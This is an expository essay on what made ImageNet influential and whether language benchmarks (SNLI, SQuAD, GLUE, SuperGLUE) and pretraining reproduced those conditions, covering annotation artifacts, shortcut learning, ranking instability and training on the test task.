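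Their further claim that a dataset without a competition will have minimal impact is too strong. MNIST had no organised competition, only LeCun's informal table of results, and Liberman shows a steep fall in errors on a collection of house numbers from Google Street View that offered little more than shared data and a metric. Researchers apparently need a public way to compare results, but not necessarily an annual event with winners.

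Robotics did have competitions, including DARPA's race for driverless cars in city traffic, but a stored dataset cannot record what would have happened if a robot had acted differently. In the ImageNet challenge, a wrong answer on one picture had no effect on the next, whereas what a robot's camera shows depends on all its previous movements. For example, if somebody films a robot driving straight down a corridor and uses the film to test a program that would have turned left, the film doesn't show what was round the corner.

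Live trials avoid this but are not repeatable. Slight differences in lighting or camera noise change the first picture, which changes the first movement and therefore the next picture, so two runs of the same program diverge. Corke and colleagues conclude that only simulation allows repeatable tests. They tested ORB-SLAM, a program that works out a camera's position from its images, by sending a simulated camera along the same route at different times of day and at different angles. The program failed under combinations of conditions that would have been hard to discover any other way.

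A simulator can let each program choose its own movements and then show it the results, but the scores are only as informative as the simulation is realistic. The contest that Corke and colleagues launched in 2018 instead asked entrants to find objects in video that simulated robots had already recorded. Everyone got the same video, so the comparison was fair, but no entrant's program controlled a robot.

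### Large private collections

The quantity of data alone does not explain why ImageNet mattered, because internet companies could assemble far more pictures, such as the Instagram collection that researchers used for pretraining. Uncurated data from the web are clearly useful for training, since Li and Krishna report that networks trained on such pictures and text now do as well as those trained on ImageNet.

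But outsiders could not train their own designs on a private collection. When its owner reported a better result, they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the pictures. The owner also needed a public test that other researchers recognised to show them how much the private data improved a network. Researchers measured the benefit of the Instagram pictures, for example, on public benchmarks such as COCO.

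### The conditions and the evidence for them

The evidence is strongest for stable rankings, because several teams tested those directly. For most of the other conditions, the evidence comes from comparing a few fields that differ in many ways. The usefulness of trained networks for other tasks did a great deal to spread deep learning, but mostly after AlexNet had won, so it helps explain ImageNet's influence rather than the breakthrough of 2012.

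| Condition | What it contributed | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| One task that most researchers accept | Sceptics took the 2012 result seriously | Moderate; few teams entered before 2012 |
| Cheap labels from untrained people | More than a million training pictures | Good for ImageNet, but CASP relied on experts |
| Automatic score with stable rankings | Quick comparisons that held up on new pictures | Strong; replications tested it |
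| Same training data for everyone | A win counted in favour of the method | Plausible, with little direct testing |
| Withheld test answers | Protection against cheating | Weak for rankings, better for contests with high stakes |
| Room to improve | Years of clear differences between systems | Clear, but mostly in hindsight |
| Free access and affordable hardware | A small university team could win | Moderate; AlexNet is the main example |
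| Published methods and code | Most entrants switched within a year | Moderate |
| Trained models useful for other tasks | Influence well beyond the contest | Strong for influence, weak for the breakthrough |
| Test items that do not depend on earlier answers | Every system faced the same pictures | Follows from how the test works; robotics shows the difficulty without it |

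## Did shared benchmarks do the same for language understanding?

Most of these conditions can hold for language too, as long as each question has one right answer. A program can determine whether one sentence follows from another, or find the words in a paragraph that answer a question, and a computer can mark the result. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers built four widely used benchmarks of this kind, SNLI, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Models passed the human score on each within three years, but it was often unclear what the models had learned.

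Earlier collections were expensive or small. For the Penn Treebank, from the early 1990s, trained annotators marked the grammatical structure of English sentences, many of them from the Wall Street Journal. Developers could train parsers, programs that work out which words belong together in a phrase, on most of the sentences and test them on the rest. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) names the treebank alongside ImageNet as a dataset that drove its field forward. But few people can label grammar without training, and parsing a sentence doesn't require understanding what it means.

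In 2005, the European network behind PASCAL VOC started contests in textual entailment, which were closer to a test of meaning. In one item, a program is given a report that the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve has died of lung cancer, and must decide whether it follows that Reeve had an accident. It doesn't follow, although Reeve did have one. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reports that each contest had fewer than a thousand examples, which limited their use for training neural networks.

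### Four benchmarks with fixed answers

Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs, to solve this problem. They showed about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new sentences: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The program has to work out which kind it is looking at:

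| Caption | New sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing | Some men are playing a sport | Entailment (true) |
| An older and younger man smiling | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor | Neutral (possibly true) |
| A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people | A man is driving down a lonely road | Contradiction (false) |

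Captions reduced an ambiguity in earlier collections, where it could be unclear whether two sentences described the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. Two captions for one photograph describe the same scene, so this ambiguity rarely arises.

Even so, people often disagreed about the labels. Four more workers labelled each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the pairs, and all five labels matched on only 58% of them. An individual label agreed with the majority 89.0% of the time, which gives a rough human score. The reviewers of ImageNet's labels had agreed with 99.7%, though they only had to say whether an object was in the picture.

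In SQuAD, the system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and selects the words that answer a question, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. For example, a paragraph about precipitation comes with a question about what causes it to fall, and the answer is "gravity". Answers come from the paragraph partly because they are easier to score than free-form ones. Workers wrote 107,785 questions on 536 articles and highlighted the answers. The website disabled copying and pasting to make them write the questions in their own words.

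They still needed two scores. Exact match requires the same words as one of the stored answers, ignoring articles and punctuation. The other score, F1, gives partial credit:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the system's words that are in the stored answer and R is the share of the stored answer's words that the system gave. If the stored answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", P is 1, R is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match gives nothing. Most human "errors" were of this harmless kind.

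*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) tested whether one system could do many different things. It combined nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. In one task, adapted from SQuAD, the system saw a question, such as the one about precipitation, and a single sentence, and judged whether the sentence contained the answer. Entrants uploaded their answers to a server, and the overall score was the plain average of the nine task scores.

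Scores on GLUE rose so quickly that its makers soon needed a replacement. For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) collected about 30 proposals and looked for tasks that most educated English speakers could do but existing systems could not. They ended up with eight tasks, including two from GLUE. In one of the eight, the system reads that somebody's body cast a shadow over the grass and chooses whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut.

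| Benchmark | First published | Best early model | Human score | Models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | August 2015 | 78.2% | 89.0% | By June 2018 |
| SQuAD (exact match) | June 2016 | 40.4% | 77.0%, later 82.3% | January 2018, for the higher figure |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | By early July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 |

OpenAI's first GPT model reached 89.9% on SNLI, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE. Most of the winning models from 2018 onwards were first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text.

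### How good were the humans?

The human scores on SQuAD are uncertain. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared one worker's answers to the test questions with those of other workers and got an F1 of 86.8%. *NewsQA* (2016) reports 80.7% using a different method, and *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 91.2%. The best published model scored 77.8% in November 2016, so after five months machines were about 3 points behind people by the lowest of these estimates and more than 13 points behind by the highest.

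Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured the human score for GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. The workers averaged 87.1, against 83.9 for the best system in May 2019. About six weeks later, the best system scored 88.4.

But on Quora's question pairs the workers had an F1 of only 59.5, against 72.1 for BERT, a language model from Google. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched Quora's labels, whereas BERT could learn from 364,000 labelled pairs what Quora counted as a duplicate. When they kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the workers' lead over BERT across all nine tasks grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Part of BERT's score therefore probably came from learning how each dataset's makers had labelled it,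 much as later ImageNet networks had learned how ImageNet was labelled.

### Guessing the label from half the item

SNLI had a more serious problem of this sort. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the new sentences without the captions, using mainly the words and word pairs they contained. The task makes no sense without the caption, since "Some men are playing a sport" could be true, possibly true or false depending on what the caption says. Yet the classifier chose the right label for 67.0% of the test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

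It could do this because the workers had fallen into habits. To write a false sentence quickly, many used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true sentence, they often replaced a word like "dog" with "animal". For a possibly true one, they often added a purpose or an adjective such as "sad", and these sentences tended to be longer. Some habits probably came from the instructions. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample true sentence mentioned animals outdoors, and the possibly true one had puppies running to catch a stick.

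Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into items the classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. The best of three full models, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group, 72.7% on the second and 86.5% overall. Some drop was inevitable because the second group excludes every item the classifier had answered correctly from the cues. The model must have learned something about how the sentences relate, since 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would achieve, but its overall score overstated its ability at inference.

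The cues also appeared outside SNLI. On MultiNLI, a similar collection drawn from sources including fiction, speech and government reports, the classifier scored 53.9%, while always guessing the most common label scored 35.4%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Adam Poliak and others in which models that saw only the second sentence beat this guessing method on six of ten datasets.

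SNLI was more vulnerable to such cues than ImageNet because its workers wrote half of every item, whereas ImageNet's workers could only accept or reject existing photographs. Having a machine write the sentences doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's second sentences scored 72% on SNLI but 88% on items written by GPT-4. Researchers still use SNLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, applies it to large language models.

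### Shortcuts through word overlap

A model that looks at both sentences can still avoid working out what they mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI were relying on three shortcuts:

| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if... | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
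| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| it is a complete grammatical part of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

These shortcuts work well on MultiNLI. Among the training examples where every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second follows from the first in 2,158 and doesn't in only 261. So McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. Every pair fits one of the shortcuts, but the second sentence follows from the first in only half of them.

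All four models they tested were almost always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the best of the four, scored 84% on MultiNLI, but it always classified a sentence such as "The judge called the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer called the judge".

The test's odd sentences may have made it harder. Mechanical Turk workers got only 76% right, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers scored 75% on one half of the test and 77% on the other, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models failed on only one half.

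McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training set, which made it about 8% larger. BERT now did very well on HANS, though it still failed on some types of sentence when they held those types back from training. Its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Someone who saw only the MultiNLI scores could not have told which version of BERT relied on the shortcuts.

### What an average hides

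GLUE and SuperGLUE combine scores from many tasks into one number, which was unnecessary for ImageNet's main task. Wang and colleagues write that they weighted every SuperGLUE task equally because they had no fair way to choose other weights. A task with few questions therefore counts as much as one with many, so a handful of questions can have a large effect on the overall score.

One of GLUE's nine tasks, WNLI, is about pronouns. In a typical problem of this type, Mark tells Pete lies that Pete puts in a book, and the system must work out which of them should have been more truthful. WNLI has only 146 test items. For over a year no system did better than the 65.1% that comes from always giving the commonest answer. Then, within a few months, new training data raised the best result to 90.4%. That is about 37 more correct answers, and it adds

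(90.4 − 65.1) / 9 = 2.8 points

to the overall score. An equal gain in accuracy on the Quora task, which has 391,000 test pairs, would take roughly 99,000 more correct answers. If the system that first stood at 88.4 had the best WNLI result, it would have scored about 85.6 without this improvement, and would not have passed the human score of 87.1.

Some benchmarks therefore ignore the size of the scores and count how often each model beats another. This makes the order of two models depend on which other models take part. Suppose A and B are strong models and W is a weak one:

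| Task | A | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 88 | 79 | 52 |
| 3 | 92 | 81 | 48 |
| 4 | 70 | 73 | 71 |
| 5 | 69 | 72 | 70 |

With only A and B in the ranking, A wins three of the five comparisons and comes first. When W joins, each model has ten comparisons. A gets six wins, three against B and three against W. B gets seven, two against A and five against W. B now comes first, although neither A nor B has changed and W is far behind both on average.

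Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates in an election. They apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published around 1950. If a benchmark combines only rankings, and its three or more tasks can rank three or more models in any way, it can't have all of these properties:

- No single task decides the outcome.
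- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which others take part.

Averaging scores avoids the problem with W, but random labels in one task can change which model comes out ahead overall. If model A leads by four points on one task and model B leads by three on another, A is half a point ahead on average. If half the items in the first task were given random labels, A's lead there would shrink to about two points. B would then be about half a point ahead overall, even though the models' order on each task would be unchanged.

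Zhang and Hardt measured how far such irrelevant changes could move models up or down the rankings of 18 existing benchmarks. They compared this with each benchmark's diversity, meaning how differently its tasks rank the models. More diverse benchmarks had less stable rankings. None had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two useless extremes, a benchmark that repeats one task and one whose tasks rank models at random.

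Their measure uses the change that disrupts the ranking most, so ordinary changes may matter less. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants a general test of language, because the wide range of tasks that is the reason to build a benchmark like GLUE also makes its ranking easier to change.

### Can any test be general?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the aim itself is mistaken. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms include one for carrots and one for things found on a wall, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They think GLUE and ImageNet are likewise finite and somewhat arbitrary collections.

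Raji and colleagues object that GLUE's makers relied on practical matters such as licences and file formats, not on a theory of what understanding requires. Its tasks are in English, mostly involve classifying one or two sentences, and barely cover how people use context to work out what a speaker means. GLUE also mixes knowledge of a language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no obvious limit. Raji and colleagues accept that such a collection can show whether a system does well across its own tasks, but they object to larger claims, such as Microsoft's description of its SuperGLUE result as "an important milestone toward general AI".

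This is a convincing objection to calling the tests general, but it doesn't make them useless. ImageNet's categories were arbitrary too, with 120 breeds of dog, and its rankings of network designs still held up on a collection with entirely different categories. Knowing how GLUE's makers chose its tasks isn't enough to determine whether its rankings carry over as well. Raji and colleagues recommend narrower benchmarks with a clear purpose, along with other methods such as systematic sets of test items and close study of errors.

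Samuel Bowman, who had helped build SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, thought benchmarks could be repaired. In 2021 Bowman and George Dahl proposed four criteria:

| Criterion | Where the benchmarks fell short |
|---|---|
| A good score should mean that the system is good at the task | BERT's MultiNLI score hardly changed when it lost its shortcuts |
| The labels should be correct and unambiguous | Workers could not reproduce Quora's labels |
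| The test should be large enough to detect small improvements | With 146 items and 90% accuracy, chance typically moves the WNLI score by 2.5 points |
| The test should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them | SuperGLUE checks for gender bias, but separately from the main score |

The third is the easiest to meet, because it mostly takes money, and the first is the hardest. Raji and colleagues quote Bowman and Dahl, who acknowledge that they know of "no simple test" for whether a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

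### Tests that change as models improve

Another idea was to keep replacing the questions. In 2020, Facebook launched Dynabench, a website where people try to write items that a current model gets wrong. Other people check the answers, developers train a better model, and a new round begins.

Dynabench grew out of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which had used three such rounds to collect sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. Its makers trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on the new pairs, and then repeated the training with only the second sentence of each:

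| Round | Both sentences | Second sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 41.5% |

The rounds produced much harder tests with weaker giveaways, though 42% is still above the roughly one third expected from guessing. But in the last two rounds, RoBERTa gained almost nothing from reading the first sentence. Poor training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same 163,000 pairs were enough for RoBERTa to score about 86% on MultiNLI. BERT had needed 943,000 of the older pairs to do as well.

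Bowman and Dahl doubted that this approach solves the underlying problem. Items chosen because they fool a model don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. They may also put that model and similar ones at an unfair disadvantage to systems with different weaknesses. Hardt, Ali Shirali and Rediet Abebe later studied the process mathematically and showed that progress can stall after only three rounds. In their analysis, disagreement among the people who label the items makes the problem worse.

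### What carried over from ImageNet

These benchmarks reproduced more of ImageNet's conditions than robotics could, but they missed some important ones:

| Condition | Did language understanding have it? |
|---|---|
| One task that most researchers accept | Partly; GLUE came closest |
| Cheap labels from untrained people | Yes, but workers' habits gave answers away |
| Automatic score with stable rankings | Automatic, but averages over varied tasks were unstable |
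| Same training data for everyone | Not for GLUE or SuperGLUE |
| Withheld test answers | Yes, for GLUE and SuperGLUE |
| Room to improve | For between one and three years |
| Free access and affordable hardware | Free data, but better scores took ever more computing |
| Published methods and code | Often; Google released BERT's code and weights |
| Trained models useful for other tasks | To some extent |
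| Test items that do not depend on earlier answers | Yes |

Language researchers never settled on one test for as long as image researchers did. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues found 1,318 language benchmarks with at least one published result, but only half had results from three or more dates. Koch, Denton and colleagues had found that work in other areas of machine learning was increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, and Ott and colleagues note that language research was an exception. Spreading work across many benchmarks may have been sensible, given how quickly each one stopped being useful.

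SNLI came closest to filling ImageNet's other role, as a dataset for training networks that could later be reused. Bowman and colleagues trained a network on SNLI and then fine-tuned it on SICK, a similar dataset with only 4,500 training examples. It scored 80.8% on SICK, compared with 71.3% for the same kind of network trained on SICK alone. Without fine-tuning, however, the SNLI network scored only 46.7%.

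SuperGLUE could not have played this role. Its task about causes, for example, has just 400 training examples, so a system had to learn most of its language skills from other data. The rules allowed almost any data, public or private. Unlike AlexNet's win, a win on SuperGLUE could therefore come from more or better text rather than a better method.

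## Did pretraining on unlabelled text take over ImageNet's role?

SuperGLUE's entrants learned most of their English from unlabelled text. In a 2018 essay for The Gradient, *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, the language researcher Sebastian Ruder had argued that such text could do for language what ImageNet's photographs had done for vision. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) Ruder used "ImageNet moment" to mean mainly the reuse of trained networks, and only secondarily the contest.

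Since 2013, language researchers had been downloading word vectors, lists of numbers that represent which words each word usually appears near, and putting them in the first layer of a new network. Every other layer started from random weights. Ruder compared this to giving a vision network only the ability to detect edges. Where labelled data were limited, word vectors usually added two or three percentage points.

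Ruder thought a language equivalent of ImageNet needed millions of examples and a task that drew on most of what the field cared about. SNLI and SQuAD covered narrow skills, and the habits of the workers who wrote their examples gave answers away. Translation had 40 million sentence pairs for English and French but far fewer for most other languages. Ruder settled on language modelling, which is predicting the next word.

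### Where the free labels come from

A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1}).

Ruder's example is the unfinished sentence "The service was poor, but the food was". Suppose the writer went on with "delicious". Cover that word and it becomes the label, without anybody having to assign one. The same works for every earlier word, so one sentence supplies a whole series of training examples:

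| Words the model sees | Word to predict | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The service | was | Grammar: a singular noun takes a singular verb |
| The service was poor, but the | food | Facts: places with service often serve food |
| The service was poor, but the food was | delicious | Context: "but" announces a contrast with "poor" |

During training, the penalty for each word is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave that word. If the model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is 3.0, and at 0.2 it is 1.6. Averaging the penalties over a text and exponentiating the result gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

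This doesn't quite force a model to understand the sentence. People write "the food was delicious" so often that a model could ignore "but" and still do fairly well, much as models did well on SNLI using only half of each item. Over millions of sentences, though, a model that uses "but" will predict better than one that doesn't, so training keeps moving the model towards using it.

### Four models from 2018

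Ruder's essay discussed three new systems, and a fourth, BERT, appeared in October of the same year:

| Model | Pretraining text | Word to predict | How others reused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | 103 million words of Wikipedia | The next one | Fine-tuned the whole network |
| ELMo | About 30 million sentences | The next one, and the previous one when reading backwards | Fed its outputs into an existing model |
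| GPT | More than 7,000 unpublished books | The next one | Fine-tuned the whole network |
| BERT | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Hidden words anywhere in the passage | Fine-tuned the whole network |

The clearest figures on labelled data come from ULMFiT. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, first trained a network on Wikipedia, then let it continue predicting words in texts from the task at hand, and only then taught it to classify them. They gave it 100 labelled examples and looked for the number that the same network needed when it started from random weights:

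| Task | Labels needed from scratch to match 100 with pretraining | The same, if the pretrained network also read the task's unlabelled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| News stories, four topics | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Pretraining helped less when labels were plentiful. On a task of sorting questions by type, with about 5,500 labelled examples, it cut the error from 10.7% to 5.7%. With 120,000 labelled news stories, the error fell only from 5.5% to 5.4%.

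*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) added ELMo's outputs to strong existing models for six tasks, leaving the models mostly unchanged, and improved results on all six. On SQuAD the F1 score rose from 81.1% to 85.8%, while on SNLI, which has over half a million labelled pairs, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. In working out who did what to whom in a sentence, a model with ELMo trained on 1% of the labelled data did about as well as one without ELMo trained on 10%.

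GPT's developers at OpenAI used a Transformer, a network design in which each position in a text can draw directly on any earlier position. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues reported the best results to date on nine of 12 tasks. The same network averaged 74.7 over eight tasks with pretraining on the books and 59.9 without it. Replacing the Transformer with an older design lowered the average by 5.6 points, so the pretraining contributed more than the new architecture.

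"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" (2018) reported early signs that a model might not need labels at all. To classify a film review, the researchers appended the word "very" and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability of coming next. Results from methods like this improved steadily during pretraining.

But GPT did poorly on RTE, a set of about 2,500 labelled sentence pairs from the textual entailment contests. It got 56.0% right, hardly better than the 53.8% of the network without pretraining on books. So pretraining didn't guarantee good results from little data. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) raised the figure to 70.1% in *BERT*. They hid 15% of the words and word pieces in a passage and trained the network to restore them using the text on both sides. In "The service was poor, but the ___ was delicious", the last word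 is a better clue to "food" than anything before the gap, and a model that processes text only from left to right can't use it.

### How this compares with reusing ImageNet networks

In both fields, one laboratory could do the long initial training once, and others could adapt the result with far less computing. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of BERT's fine-tuning results within an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, or in a few hours on a graphics processor. Vision researchers had gone further than language researchers in reducing the need for labels. Ruder cites work in which a network trained on ImageNet needed as few as one labelled picture per category for a new task.

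On tasks with plenty of labels, pretraining may have mattered more for language than for vision. Object detectors trained from scratch for long enough often caught up with pretrained ones. On MultiNLI, which has about 393,000 labelled training pairs, GPT's network scored six points lower without pretraining than with it, although Radford and colleagues don't establish whether longer training would have closed the gap. They also found that each additional layer transferred from the pretrained model helped, which supports Ruder's complaint that word vectors had carried over too little.

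Ruder predicted that within a year most people in the field would be downloading language models instead of word vectors. This was about right, given how quickly such models took over the GLUE leaderboard. Ruder also expected that text alone would not teach a model most common sense, and that a single model would be poorly suited to some tasks. The second expectation now looks less accurate than the first, since developers compare individual models across dozens of tasks.

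### A score no longer isolated the method

Unlabelled text took over only one of ImageNet's two roles, training networks that other people could reuse. ImageNet's pictures had also been the common training set that made the contest fair.

This difficulty had already appeared with BERT. Devlin and colleagues made one version the same size as GPT for comparison, and it scored 66.4% on RTE, ten points more than GPT. But it was also trained on about four times as much text, including all of English Wikipedia's prose. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the lead came from predicting words using context on both sides and how much came from Wikipedia. A laboratory can retrain its own model with one thing changed, as Radford's team did, but GLUE ranked whatever models people submitted.

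Later developers could also gain an advantage by choosing training text with the test in mind. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. The model is trained on material similar to the test. Training on the test data, by contrast, uses the actual questions, and everybody agrees that the result is worthless. The makers of the Qwen models, for example, mixed questions and instructions with answers into the pretraining text. StabilityAI rewrote some of its training data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta tried different mixtures of text for Gemma and Llama 3 and used benchmark results to choose among them.

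A developer can match pretraining data to a benchmark without cheating or writing any questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and by default keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of the text. Models trained on the selected text do better on those benchmarks.

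### Fifty-six models and an equal chance to prepare

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know how much of the recent progress came from such preparation. They took 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights and tested them on two of the most influential benchmarks of the time. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K has school arithmetic problems that take several steps. They split the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report these practices, and fitted the formula

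A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to pretrain it, c is the amount below which models do no better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

That lead was large. Then they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and it disappeared. As a check, they created a gap on purpose by fine-tuning some of the older models and not others, and then removed it by preparing both groups equally:

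| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal preparation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with preparation over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Those two groups after equal preparation | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The half-point leads are too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which started at the level of guessing and gained more than ten points.

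A second experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models did better mainly because they had memorised test questions leaked onto the web. In the usual form of MMLU, a model is given four options and has to pick one. In the alternative, called a cloze test, it is given only the question, and a program checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Both forms require the same knowledge, yet the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to 0.8 points in the cloze version. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use the cloze form, and the newer models had no significant lead on them until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which produced a lead of 11 to 12 points. The newer models were evidently better at taking multiple-choice tests, but didn't necessarily know more.

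Equal preparation also changed comparisons between developers. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the older Pythia models had looked no better than guessing, but afterwards all three families improved with computation in much the same way. The best score available for a given amount of computation had risen since November 2023, but equal preparation shrank that gain to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

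These results are about what developers got for a given amount of computing. They don't imply that AI had stopped improving, because developers were also using far more computing. Some newer models were much smaller for the same training computation, so they were cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion. People who use a model without training it further still benefit from its preparation, whatever its source.

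Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think nobody could enforce a ban on the practice, and they don't want one. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

### How far equal preparation restores the rankings

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) applied the remedy on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then examined how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models.

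They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For two benchmarks, it counts the pairs of models that both put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders:

τ = (same − opposite) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues found an average tau of 0.51 for the models as released. If we ignore ties, this means that two benchmarks on average ordered about 450 of the 1,830 possible pairs of the 61 models differently, or one in four. After equal preparation, the average tau was 0.74, which corresponds to about 240 pairs, or one in eight. Agreement improved for 95% of the 276 possible pairings of benchmarks.

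| Rankings compared | As released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks with one another | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks with each other | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| A benchmark of paraphrases (MRPC) with the others | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity on new text with the benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The last row covers next-word prediction itself. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on 2025 text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and a collection of scientific papers. Researchers had largely stopped ranking models by perplexity because it seemed to have little to do with usefulness. After equal preparation, perplexity rankings agreed with the benchmark rankings about as well as the benchmark rankings agreed with one another.

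This is a considerable improvement, but the rankings are still less stable than in the ImageNet era, when nine network designs kept exactly the same order on a different collection of pictures. The comparison is a little unfair to language models, because those nine designs were mostly well separated and the 24 benchmarks test different skills. But the language models ranged from 70 million to about 14 billion weights. Any reasonable test should rank the largest above the smallest, and such easy pairs raise the average. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six candidate benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as too many models failing to improve, so the remaining ones may suit the method better than most.

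The analysis suggests why the rankings become more alike. If models differed only in general ability, a single number per model would account for nearly all the variation in their scores. For the models as released, the best such number explained 69% of the variation. After equal preparation, it explained 85%, and a model's number rose with the computation used in its pretraining. Among Qwen's models alone, it explained 93%. Much of a model's apparent strength on particular tests may therefore have come from preparation for them.

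Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has practical limits. Fine-tuning costs money, many newer benchmarks come without training data, and some companies don't let outsiders easily fine-tune their models. That restriction excludes some of the models people most want to compare.

Scores also depend on which examples a model practises on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared the same small model with 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked reasoning problems. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Preparing models equally therefore again requires choosing a training set, though a far smaller one.

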